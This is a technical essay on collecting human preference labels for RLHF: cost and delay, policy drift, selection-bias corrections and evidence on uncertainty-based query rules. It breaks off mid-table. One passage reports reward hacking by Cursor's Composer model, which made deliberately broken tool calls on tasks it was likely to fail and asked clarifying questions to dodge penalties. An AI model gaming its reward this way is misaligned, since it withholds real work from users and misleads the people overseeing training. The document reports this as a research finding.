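Training on a small number of labels can also make a model worse. Banerjee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on varying numbers of human comparisons between summaries and measured how often an AI judge preferred its summaries to reference ones. Before this training, the model won 41% of the time. After training on 769 comparisons, which cost $1,000 at their price, it won only 28%, and it needed about 6,000 comparisons, or $7,800 worth, to recover its original win rate. A relabeling loop is in a better position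 because it adds new labels to a large existing set, but the result is a reason not to train on a small new batch alone.

### From request to delivery

Labeling projects run at very different speeds. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries worked on HelpSteer3, making 19 to 32 judgments each on average. Its answers came from models that were popular when annotation began in August 2024, and the dataset was released in March 2025. Skywork-Reward-V2 relied on fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. A large crowd can finish a big batch quickly, but thousands of people must learn the instructions to make a few dozen judgments each. A small team learns them once but can't speed up much when a training run suddenly needs more labels.

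Developers who buy from a labeling firm also wait for a place in its schedule. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, a post from Lambert's newsletter written after Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, describes the sequence:

1. The developer finds a firm willing to take the job. The firms have more demand than they can meet and favor well-known customers.
2. The two sides agree on a contract and on detailed instructions with examples of difficult cases.
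3. The firm books raters. For mathematics and coding, developers have to reserve a slot weeks in advance.
4. Labels arrive in weekly batches. Hugging Face's contract ran for six weeks, with the first weeks set aside for calibration.
5. By the fourth or fifth week, the developer hopes to see the labels improve the model.

Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. If the stages were weekly, as batches usually are, the collection took more than three months.

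In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which the buyer throws out much of the first batches while both sides work out what they want. At $8 per usable pair, such a contract yields about 62,000 pairs.

In the last weeks of its labeling contract, Hugging Face had not yet gotten meaningful improvements from its labels. Interconnects reports that the team still had to collect comparisons of answers from models it no longer had confidence in, because the raters were already booked.

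### How far the policy moves in the meantime

Refitting the model adds little to the delay. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 math examples took about an hour on a GPU that rented for $1.75 an hour. Collecting 10,000 comparisons at five minutes each takes 833 hours of human work and costs about $13,000.

The harm from waiting for labels depends on how far the policy moves in the meantime. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning runs gives a rough estimate. On this curve, the share of the peak improvement that remains depends only on how far the policy has moved, as a multiple of the distance at which improvement peaks. At 1.5 times that distance, the policy has lost 11% of its peak improvement. At twice the distance it has lost 39%, and at 2.7 times it is no better than when training began.

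Suppose the peak comes 24 hours into a run, the distance grows in proportion to training time, and the trigger sends out a request early, after 12 hours. The policy keeps training while raters work:

| Labels return after | Hours of training by then | Distance relative to the peak | Share of peak improvement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 13 | 0.54 | 87%, still rising |
| 12 hours | 24 | 1.0 | 100% |
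| 24 hours | 36 | 1.5 | 89% |
| 36 hours | 48 | 2.0 | 61% |
| 53 hours | 65 | 2.7 | none |
| 1 week | 180 | 7.5 | worse than the starting policy |

A KL penalty would slow the movement, and real runs don't drift at a constant rate, so the hours are only illustrative. A warning has to come early enough for the new labels to arrive before the damage. Ten raters who are ready to start can return 1,000 single labels within about a day. If the labels take a week, even a warning in the first minute of this run would be too late.

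Developers can undo the loss by going back to the saved copy of the policy that wrote the labeled answers, but they then discard a day's computation. Pausing training when they request labels wastes the same day if the hardware would otherwise sit idle. In that case continuing is the better choice, since they can keep the extra training if raters find nothing wrong. If the hardware has other work waiting, pausing wastes little computing time.

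How much it is worth paying for faster labels depends on the size of the run. At $1.75 an hour, eight idle GPUs cost $336 a day, about a quarter of the price of 1,000 crowd labels. A thousand idle GPUs cost $42,000 a day, so a large premium for speed would be worth paying. A hundred raters could finish 1,000 comparisons in 50 minutes for the same wages as ten raters taking a working day, if enough trained raters were available at that moment.

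Small, frequent requests keep labels closer to the current policy, but there is a limit to how small they can usefully be. Ten raters would need about half an hour to produce the 64 labels for each of Asghari and colleagues' updates, so the policy would either wait that long between updates or keep training before the labels arrive. Xu and colleagues found that spreading the human labels over several rounds raised accuracy by up to 4.2% compared with collecting them all at once. Labeling 4% of the data per round instead of 8% brought no significant benefit, and they recommend about two batches because each extra round takes more GPU time and another exchange with the raters.

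The answers in the experiment didn't change between rounds, so it doesn't test the main reason for asking often, which is that the policy changes. More than two rounds may well help when it does. But a batch of about 1,600 labels, the size used per round on the HH-RLHF data, would take ten raters nearly two working days at five minutes per label. That delay suits a loop that alternates between training and labeling much better than one that trains continuously.

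### Irregular requests and fixed contracts

A trigger requests labels when the reward model becomes uncertain, so it may request none for two weeks and then thousands in a day. According to Interconnects, labeling firms manage their workforce much as AI labs manage their computing clusters, so a customer can't simply postpone a booked collection.

Irregular demand can make a full-time team's labels expensive or slow. Five raters at $16 an hour cost $3,200 a week and can label about 2,400 pairs. In a quiet week the trigger might select only 50 pairs, about four hours' work for one rater, and each label then costs $64. When the policy starts producing a new kind of response and the trigger selects 6,000 pairs, the team needs two and a half weeks to label them. Hiring raters only when needed avoids paying for idle weeks, but new raters have to go through calibration, which is when buyers throw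 out the most labels.

A more practical arrangement is to order a fixed number of labels per week and use the uncertainty estimate only to choose which pairs to label. In busy weeks, the query rule ranks the flagged pairs and the raters label the top 2,400. In quiet weeks, they fill the quota with randomly chosen pairs, including ones the reward model is confident about, which provides audit and calibration labels that a trigger alone would never collect. The drawback is that the threshold no longer limits spending. A sudden rise in flagged pairs is still a reason to stop training until the queue is shorter.

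### Labels from people who are already there

Staff who use the model at work can label its answers as part of the job. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a company that used to label in spreadsheets, which took three months per model update, and switched to annotation during live customer support. Forty support agents each labeled about 11 cases a day, or about 440 in total, and stayed about as productive as colleagues who didn't label anything. At that rate, the 5,000 cases in the experiment would take less than 12 working days. The agents know the subject, and the company already pays them. But they can label only the cases that customers bring, and the daily total can't rise much when the reward model needs more labels.

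A product with many users can collect choices much faster. Lambert describes how ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers side by side, while other products ask for a thumbs up or down. In principle, a developer could show the second answer only when the reward model is uncertain about the pair. Individual choices are noisy. If 55% of users prefer one style, a developer needs about 270 votes for a 95% chance that the majority favors it. A popular product could collect those in minutes, though the users would be voting on many different prompts.

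*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the programming tool Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' behavior without asking them anything. The system records how users respond to the model's edits, turns the responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version, all in about five hours. Feedback on an edit usually arrives within an hour. The edits being judged therefore come from the current policy or one very close to it, which is hard to achieve with commissioned labels. In a comparison on live traffic, edits from the improved model were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

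The signal is so noisy that each update needs a large batch, and the policy learned to exploit it. Composer sometimes has to call a tool, such as a command that reads a file. The company discarded examples with invalid calls, so the model learned to avoid bad rewards by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

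Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users, who want their work done. That is plausible for outright failures. In the second case, however, the company's own monitoring caught the problem, not its users, and users who stop at a question leave little trace in the data.

Users also see only what the deployed policy writes for them. A reward model may be unsure about answers that no responsible company would show to the public, such as the drug answer with ten times the right dose, which a patient might follow.

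Both of Composer's tricks relied on cases that earned no penalty, and triggered relabeling can also create such cases. If developers leave out of training every answer that is too uncertain to trust but not worth a label, the policy is never penalized for bad answers of that kind. Keeping a small penalty on these answers, or labeling a random few, would fix this.

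## How uncertainty-based queries bias the collected data

Labels collected by an uncertainty trigger describe the answers the reward model is unsure about, not the policy's output as a whole. Developers who treat them as a representative sample can misjudge the reward model's accuracy, set the next threshold wrong and train the reward model on a skewed mix of answers. Labeling a few randomly chosen answers as well guards against this. Developers can also correct the mix if they know how likely each pair was to be sent to a rater. Differences between raters are harder to correct for, because people often disagree about the uncertain pairs.

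### A misleading accuracy figure

Suppose a policy has written 10,000 pairs of answers. The reward model predicts the rater's choice 95% of the time on 9,000 easy pairs and 60% of the time on 1,000 hard pairs. Its true accuracy across all 10,000 pairs is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%.

The developers can afford 1,000 labels, and their query rule spends 80% of them on hard pairs. The reward model is right on 480 of the 800 hard pairs and 190 of the 200 easy ones, so its measured accuracy is 67%. To correct this, the developers can weight each label by the pair type's share of the pool divided by its share of the labels. Hard pairs get 10/80 = 0.125 and easy pairs get 90/20 = 4.5:

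(800 × 0.125 × 60% + 200 × 4.5 × 95%) / 1,000 = 91.5%

Without weights, even the trend in measured accuracy between rounds is unreliable. If the next round's labels were half hard and half easy, measured accuracy would rise to 77.5% even if the reward model had not changed.

The same bias affects the next threshold. The reward model is wrong on only 8.5% of this pool, so developers who would accept a 10% error rate don't need raters for it. But the error rate estimated from the raw labels is 33%, so the developers would keep paying for labels on hard pairs. Conformal calibration also needs randomly chosen pairs to avoid this bias.

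Sorting the labels by the reward model's confidence only partly corrects this bias. If the query rule depends only on confidence, the labeled pairs at 80% confidence are representative of all pairs at that confidence. A rule based on ensemble disagreement does not have this property. Suppose the ensemble members disagree on half of the pairs at 80% confidence, and the reward model is right on 70% of those and 90% of the rest. Labeling only the pairs they disagree on would make a well-calibrated model look overconfident by ten points.

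### Weighting each label by its chance of selection

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, built the correction into the collection of labels. Their learner sees one item at a time:

1. Use the labels so far to set a probability p of asking about the item.
2. Decide at random, with that probability, whether to ask.
3. If a label arrives, store it with a weight of 1/p.
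4. Refit the model to minimize the total weighted error.

Each labeled item is weighted by 1/p, where p is its chance of selection. An item with a 2% chance gets a weight of 50 because it represents about 50 similar items. Since p × 1/p = 1, the weighted error is correct on average, whatever rule sets p. In the example, a hard pair has an 80% chance of selection and an easy pair about 2.2%, so their weights are 1.25 and 45. Dividing both by ten, the number of pairs per label, gives 0.125 and 4.5.

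Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that a model fitted this way approaches the best available one as data accumulate, provided p never falls below a fixed minimum. Some earlier query methods could settle on a worse model even with unlimited labels.

Beygelzimer and colleagues' learner sets p, the probability of requesting a label, to the largest difference in loss on the item between candidate models that still fit the labels about equally well. This is close to using ensemble disagreement as a probability. The number of requests then grows roughly as ηT plus a term proportional to the square root of T, ignoring logarithms, where T is the number of items seen and η is the best model's loss. If even the best reward model mispredicts a quarter of raters' choices, the ηT term means the learner keeps asking about a steady share of pairs. Ji and colleagues' theoretical learner eventually stops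 asking, but it relies on a reward of a known form, whereas Beygelzimer and colleagues don't assume that any candidate model is correct.

In RLHF, developers usually choose from a pool and don't pick the same pair twice, so the chances change as the pool shrinks. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for this case. With N pairs in the pool and M labels to collect, the m-th label gets a weight of

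1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

where q is the probability that the rule picks that pair at that step. If the rule picks at random, every weight is 1. In the example, the weight of a hard pair starts at 0.21 and falls to 0.03 as hard pairs run out, while the weight of an easy pair rises from 4.15 to 4.89. The averages are 0.125 and 4.5, as before.

This correction fails when the trigger has a fixed threshold, because pairs on the confident side of the threshold have no chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues show that the weighted estimate then leaves out exactly the errors on those pairs. If the developers label only hard pairs, the weighted error rate is 4% of the pool instead of 8.5%. The reward model then appears to be 96% accurate, which is better than it is, whereas the raw labels made it look much worse. The omitted errors include mistakes that all the ensemble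 members share.

The weights also correct only for how answers were chosen from the pool. Beygelzimer and colleagues assume that items keep coming from the same distribution, but the policy's answers change with training. Liu and colleagues describe valid inference from adaptively collected comparisons as a largely open problem when raters differ from one another.

### Large weights make estimates noisy

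The correction gives the right accuracy on average, but a single estimate, such as the 91.5% here, can be quite inaccurate. Each easy pair that the reward model gets wrong lowers the estimate by 0.45 points, and each hard one by about 0.01, so the 200 easy labels determine almost the whole estimate. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, is 1.4 points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 randomly chosen pairs. About 400 random labels would measure accuracy just as well.

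If the rule had picked only 10 easy pairs, each would have a weight of 90. One wrong prediction among them would lower the estimate by 9 points, and the standard error would be about 6 points. According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, a rule whose smallest selection probability is p may also need, in the worst case, up to 2/p² times as many labels as ordinary learning, which is 8 times as many at p = 0.5 and 200 times as many at p = 0.1.

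Weighting isn't always this wasteful. The best split for measuring accuracy in the example is about 800 easy pairs and 200 hard ones, which lowers the standard error to 0.8 points. Each hard pair would then be 2.25 times as likely to reach a rater as an easy one, compared with 36 times under the query rule. Labels chosen to train the reward model are therefore poorly suited to measuring its accuracy.

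Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, choose labels specifically for measurement. They collect more labels where a model is uncertain, rely on its predictions where it is confident, and still get valid confidence intervals. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) uses a similar correction for quantities computed from several items at once. For a simple average, such as the share of raters who prefer the policy's new answers to its old ones, the estimate is

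average prediction over all pairs + weighted average of (label − prediction) over the labeled pairs

The predictions cover every pair, and the labels are used only to correct errors in those predictions. If the predictions are good, the corrections are small, so large weights do less damage.

### When the bias helps training

Removing the bias makes measurement more accurate, but Farquhar and colleagues found that whether it also improves training depends on the model. They first fitted a straight line to points that didn't lie on one. The query rule picked unusual points, which pulled the line toward them, and the corrective weights brought it back almost to the line fitted to the whole pool.

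They then trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognize handwritten digits, using an unbalanced dataset with some wrong labels. The weights again removed the bias in the estimated error, but the network trained with them did slightly worse on the test images than one trained without them. Variations on the experiment gave the same result or no difference.

A straight line compromises among all the points, so its fit depends heavily on the mix of points. A flexible network can fit unusual examples without changing its predictions much elsewhere. It also overfits, which makes its error lower on the training data than on new data. Choosing the hardest examples raises the training error. In the digit experiment, the two effects were about the same size and partly cancelled, so removing one left the full effect of the other.

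A reward model with billions of parameters resembles the neural network that Farquhar and colleagues tested, so developers can probably train it on the raw labels. The answer is less clear for a linear head on a frozen backbone. A head with 3,584 weights resembles their straight-line model when trained on 100,000 labels, but with 1,000 labels it can fit nearly anything and will overfit. These are extrapolations from images and toy data, since Farquhar and colleagues didn't test preference labels.

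They do recommend the weights for evaluating a finished model, because overfitting is no longer an issue there. They also expect the weights to matter less in training when the training data differ from what the model will face, because that mismatch outweighs the bias from the query rule. This mismatch occurs when a policy has moved far from its labeled answers.

### Raters often disagree about uncertain pairs

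Weights can restore the right mix of pairs, but they don't improve the quality of each label. In *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), raters preferred different answers on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and on 24% of those in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. These counts exclude pairs on which every rater had only a slight preference or none. The study's weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

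Most of this disagreement did not come from carelessness. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the divided pairs and found that length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, compared with only 14% and 24% for factual errors and similar faults. Some raters want a 350-word answer about whether to give a gold or silver necklace, and others want 50 words.

An uncertainty trigger would collect more of the pairs that divide raters only if the model's uncertainty tracks the raters' disagreement. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) tested eight vision models and found correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement. People labeled the emotion in 3,572 photographs of faces, which is a matter of judgment much like a preference. The paper's figures imply that raters were divided on 88% of the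 photographs on which the models disagreed and 59% of those on which the models agreed.

Disagreement among the eight models did pick out contested photographs, but the models were unanimous on nearly half of those that divided people. Singh and Pakrashi count an image as contested if even one rater dissented. This makes contested images look more common than they are, especially in their second dataset, where about 50 people rated each image.

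Ordinary reward models can also clearly favor one response when raters are divided. One that Zhang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 gave an average score gap of 1.22 to pairs on which raters were divided, compared with 1.57 to pairs on which they agreed. A rule that requests new labels when the two scores are nearly tied would miss many of the divided pairs.

Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, separates two ways in which difficult cases can damage the labels. The first is exposure: the query rule collects more wrong labels. If raters choose the less popular answer on 2% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones, a random sample with 10% hard pairs would contain 4.3% such labels, while a sample with 80% hard pairs would contain 20.4%. The second is location: the same number of errors can do more harm when they fall in a pattern. If tired raters consistently pick the shorter of two hard answers,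 the reward model learns to favor short answers.

### Experts and groups

Hiring specialists doesn't necessarily remove the disagreement. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 model responses to invented mental health messages. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight criteria, below 0.40, a common minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a developer would most want reliable labels.

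In interviews, one of the three psychiatrists said they put safety first, another said they prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Three people are too few to show how common such splits are. Some of the measured disagreement would also disappear if they compared responses instead of rating them, because a psychiatrist who rates everything a point lower still ranks two responses the same way. But a clinician who wants an immediate referral and one who wants to keep the person talking would choose different responses. If the trigger sends each difficult pair to only one of them, the reward model learns the approach of whoever was on duty.

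The same thing can happen with groups of ordinary raters. Suppose two equally large groups of users agree on easy pairs but differ on hard ones, where 80% of the first group and 30% of the second prefer the shorter answer. Overall, 55% of users prefer it. If an urgent batch goes out when 80% of the available raters belong to the first group, 70% of the labels on hard pairs favor the shorter answer, and the reward model learns a score gap of 0.85 instead of 0.20. Hard pairs make up 10% of the labels in a random sample but 80% after targeted selection, so the skew affects far more of the data.

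What developers should do about a divided vote depends on why they are asking. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters:

- Extension: raters apply the designers' own standards to cases the designers have no time for. Designers can treat disagreement as noise and overrule a label they think is wrong.
- Evidence: raters help to establish a fact. For a question about drug doses, developers need qualified raters and should look for agreement. For a question about what a community finds offensive, the split itself is the fact they want.
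- Authority: raters decide on behalf of the public. They must be a random or representative group, and low agreement among them is no sign of bad work.

In an ordinary dataset, a developer can leave this question unsettled for most pairs because most raters would choose the same answer anyway. When a query rule favors contested pairs, the question affects a large share of the labels.

### Pairs that the model cannot learn from

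Some pairs stay uncertain no matter how many labels they get. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, they tested eight ways of choosing examples with five models and four datasets, and saw little or no improvement over random choice.

To find out why, they trained a model on the whole pool and recorded its confidence in the correct answer to each question throughout training. On 25–30% of the examples, that confidence stayed low and barely changed. Some of these questions required outside knowledge or reading text in the picture, and others had several valid answers, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held many things. The query rules picked these examples first because the models were uncertain about them. The models learned little from the labels,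 so the rules kept picking similar examples.

When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly these examples, the query rules needed only a third to half as many labels as random choice. Removing a quarter or a tenth of the pool helped less. This helps explain the problem more than solve it, because identifying which examples to remove required labels for the entire pool. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023), which tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, also found that every query rule performed poorly and investigated the same explanation.

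Reward models face similar cases, such as the two drug answers that differ only in the dose, if the backbone lacks the medical knowledge. Labeling more such pairs would not teach it much of that knowledge. A developer can check for this by grouping labeled pairs by type and measuring whether predictions on new pairs of that type improve. If 200 labels make no difference, more probably won't help either, though users may still need correct answers to those questions. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest training a classifier, updated between rounds, to tell learnable examples from the rest.

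### What the remedies cost

Farquhar and colleagues describe a simple way to give every pair a chance of selection, known as epsilon-greedy. With a small probability ε, the developers pick a pair at random, and otherwise they follow the query rule. A random share of ε also limits the largest weight to about 1/ε. The table shows the effect in the running example, assuming that the query rule would otherwise pick only hard pairs:

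| Random share | Easy pairs labeled | Hard pairs labeled | Largest weight | Standard error of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 991 | 100 | 6.5 points |
| 5% | 45 | 955 | 20 | 2.9 points |
| 10% | 90 | 910 | 10 | 2.1 points |
| 22% | 200 | 800 | 4.5 | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 450 | 550 | 2 | 0.9 points |

The 80/20 split from the start of the section results from choosing 22% of the comparisons at random. These 222 labels cost about $295 at crowd prices, and most of them confirm what the reward model already predicts. Only 10 of the 200 easy labels reveal a mistake, compared with 320 of the 800 hard ones. Developers who don't want to calculate weights can measure accuracy on the 222 random labels alone, with a standard error of 1.9 points. They can also use these labels to calibrate the next threshold.

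The best share of random queries depends on how good the uncertainty estimates are. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, note that inaccurate estimates can make targeted sampling noisier than random sampling. Their method mixes the two according to the quality of the estimates, so it is never worse than random sampling. In one simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), the best mix for uncertainty sampling was typically 75% random. That simulation estimated a statistical quantity and did not train a model, so the figure may not apply to relabeling. But Gleave and Irving found a correlation of 0.36 between disagreement and error, which is weak enough that 1% random queries would be too few.

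Storing the selection probabilities takes one number per label. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that an exact correction is possible only when the algorithm knows how likely each selection was. The main drawback is that the selection rule has to be random. It has to draw pairs with probabilities that rise with uncertainty instead of always taking the most uncertain ones, so it sometimes skips a better pair. The stored probabilities become more useful as the labels get older, because a later reward model with a different backbone will be uncertain about different pairs. Without the probabilities, its developers can't tell how the old labels misrepresent the pool they came from.

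Repeated labels are the most expensive remedy. If each rater picks the more popular answer 75% of the time, a single label is wrong 25% of the time, the majority of three 16%, and the majority of five 10%. Three labels cost $4 per pair, but asking a third rater only when the first two differ gives the same majority for about $3.17, using 2.4 labels on average. On a pair that divides people 55 to 45, the majority of three picks the more popular answer only 57% of the time, so the extra votes are more useful for showing that the pair is contested than for choosing a winner.

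Developers can keep information about rater disagreement by training on the share of votes for each answer. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) questions the usual assumption that each item has one true label, but points out that people are not naturally equipped to give a distribution of answers, so the distribution has to come from several raters. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models trained on every individual vote still scored divided pairs much like agreed ones. A reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer distinguished the two better. Compared with the ordinary models, it was 16 percentage points more likely to rank a randomly chosen divided pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one.

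Collecting three labels on every pair is too expensive for most loops, but relabeling a sample is cheap. Collecting a second label on 100 of the hard pairs costs about $133 and gives an estimate of how often raters agree to within 4 or 5 percentage points, which is enough to tell 60% agreement from 80%. Recording which rater gave each label costs nothing extra. In the example with two groups, developers who had recorded group membership could restore the 55% preference for shorter answers by weighting the first group's labels by 0.625 and the second's by 2.5.

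## Whether choosing queries by uncertainty beats random choice

Choosing pairs by uncertainty skews the collected labels and takes extra computation, so it is worth doing only if each label improves the reward model or the policy more than a label on a randomly chosen pair would. Two studies by a team at Google DeepMind report needing about a tenth as many labels. Two studies by university groups find that the usual uncertainty rules do no better than random choice and often do worse. In all four studies, a model supplied the labels.

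| Study | Policy | Labeler | Labels | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Gemini Nano, never updated | Reward model built on Gemini Pro | Up to about 40,000 | Two random answers from the policy | Best rule needed about a tenth of the labels |
| Asghari and colleagues | Gemma, 9 billion parameters | Reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Up to 200,000 | Offline RLHF, and online RLHF with random pairs | Under 20,000 labels matched 200,000 offline |
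| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Four models, 1.7 to 7 billion | Three reward models and the GPT-5 family | 10,000 per run | Random pairs from the current policy | Random ahead in 17 of 27 comparisons |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Tulu 3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 235 billion | About 60,000 | Random pair from 30 models' answers | Usual rules trained worse policies than random |

### Tenfold savings with simulated raters

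Dwaracherla and colleagues did not train the policy, so their results reflect only the reward model. In each round, Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers to each of 32 prompts, and a query rule picked one pair per prompt. A simulated rater then chose between the two answers. This rater was a reward model fitted to public human comparisons, and it predicted about 75% of the human choices in held-out data. It sampled each choice from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it could pick the answer with the lower score.

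To test the reward model, the team had it pick the best of 100 new answers to each of 2,048 new prompts. The score was the simulated rater's average probability of preferring that pick to an ordinary Gemini Nano answer. Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 labels to reach the score that random pairs reached with 30,000. Boltzmann exploration was the best of the rules that used a single reward model, but it fell well short of double Thompson sampling. Infomax did very well early on and then dropped far behind.

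The advantage may be less than tenfold, because each reward model trained only on its latest 3,200 labels. The double Thompson model could still train on all of its 3,000 labels, but the random-choice model could train on only about a tenth of its 30,000, although its weights would have kept some of what it learned from the rest. Refitting it on all 30,000 might have narrowed the gap.

Asghari and colleagues trained the policy as well, and compared four versions of RLHF:

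- **Offline:** collect all the labels on the starting policy's answers, fit the reward model, then train the policy once.
- **Periodic:** repeat the offline procedure every 25,600 labels, using the latest policy's answers.
- **Online:** update the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the policy writes sixteen answers and the rater compares two of them chosen at random.
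- **Information-directed:** the same as online, but the rater compares the two answers with the highest infomax variance.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed version matched the offline version trained on 200,000. These versions differ in both when the models are updated and how the pairs are chosen, so only comparing the information-directed version with the online version isolates the effect of uncertainty. The periodic version can't help separate the two effects at 20,000 labels, because it hasn't finished its first round.

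The paper plots four win-rate curves, but its text gives no number for the gap between the online and information-directed versions. It reports that the online and periodic versions also did much better than offline RLHF, and describes the gains from online learning and from uncertainty as both "enormous". So uncertainty accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. For example, if online updating alone had cut the labels needed by a factor of four, uncertainty would have contributed a further factor of 2.5.

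The information-directed version also used small neural networks as reward model heads instead of a linear head. Asghari and colleagues report that a neural network head didn't improve the other versions, so the difference between the two online curves probably comes from the choice of pairs.

### The thousandfold projection

The same paper projects that one million labels would match offline RLHF with one billion, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used at most 200,000 labels, one per prompt. One billion is 5,000 times that number.

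To get there, they fitted each curve with the formula

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants for each method. Under this formula, the number of labels that offline RLHF needs grows as a fixed power of the number the other method needs. For the gain to rise from ten times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at one million, that power has to be about 2.2. Each doubling of the information-directed labels would then match a 4.5-fold increase in offline labels. If both methods needed labels in the same proportion as at 20,000, one million labels would match only ten million.

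The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising toward 100%. In the team's earlier experiment with Gemini Nano, every curve appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. Aouad and colleagues found that the benefit of more labels grows very slowly, which suggests that offline RLHF may level off too. If it levels off below the win rate that the online method reaches, no number of offline labels would match that rate, and the ratio would be meaningless.

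Some support for large savings comes from outside Google DeepMind. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) picks the most uncertain items from a fixed dataset of prompts and answer pairs. On a task that rewards positive sentiment, a reward model trained on 5% of the data chosen this way was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. Policies trained with the method beat those trained with the random baseline 60% of the time. However, Gleave and Irving found no gain over random choice in a similar setting with summaries.

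### Random pairs in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which selects first by entropy and then by the gap in implicit reward. The policy trains with online DPO on 10,000 labels, using each label four times. The experiments cover harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with up to four policies and several labelers per task, and most results are averages over three runs. The model that supplies the labels also judges the final policy against the starting one.

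Counting all 27 combinations of task, labeler and policy, random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 and the active rule in 10. The results depended on the labeler:

| Task, labeler and policy | Random | Active rule |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instructions, GPT-5-mini, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
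| Harmlessness, Skywork, Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma 2B | 54.9% | 75.9% |

Using the same number of labels, random choice beat the active rule in all six comparisons in which a GPT-5 model supplied the labels. In two of the three comparisons on general instructions, the policy trained with the active rule scored slightly below 50%, so it was no better than before training.

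The paper finds one benefit of the active rule, which is that it helped avoid policy collapse. Training with random pairs sometimes made a policy collapse, with a large drop in accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. With Gemma 2B on the harmlessness task and the Beaver labeler, accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under random choice and rose by 0.1 under the active rule. With DeBERTa, a weaker labeler, it fell by 12.4 points under random choice and by 0.4 under the active rule.

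The spread between runs suggests that these averages usually reflect the collapse of one run in three. On the harmlessness task, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in three settings with random choice and in none with the active rule. On general instructions, it fell that far in three settings under each method. The active rule may reduce collapse, but three large drops compared with six for random choice is too little evidence to establish this, since each drop probably came from one or two failed runs.

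The active rule also took 181 seconds per cycle of labeling and training, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random choice. The paper treats this as a strong argument against using the rule. It is a strong argument when the labels come from an AI and cost a cent or two each, but the extra time hardly matters with human labels, because a batch of 64 crowd comparisons costs about $85 at $1.33 each, while three extra minutes on a GPU that rents for $10 an hour cost 50 cents.

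### A policy and a reward model trained on the same pairs

*ActiveUltraFeedback* helps to explain the conflict because it trains both a policy and a reward model on each set of pairs. Thirty language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answer about 60,000 prompts. A query rule picks two answers per prompt, and an AI judge labels them. An ensemble of small heads updates after every 64 prompts to guide the next choices. *ActiveUltraFeedback* then uses the complete dataset to train the policy with DPO and a separate reward model from scratch.

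Besides infomax and double Thompson sampling, the team tried rules meant to pick pairs of answers that differ widely in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws a plausible score for every answer and takes the highest, then draws new scores and takes the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer could plausibly beat the other by the most. A simpler rule, which needs no labels, always pairs the answers of a 0.6-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and treats the larger model's answer as better.

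One column of the table gives the average quality gap between the preferred and rejected answers on the judge's scale of 1 to 5. The other columns show the improvement over the base model in points, averaged over four tests for the policy and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

| Rule | Quality gap | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Infomax | 0.51 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
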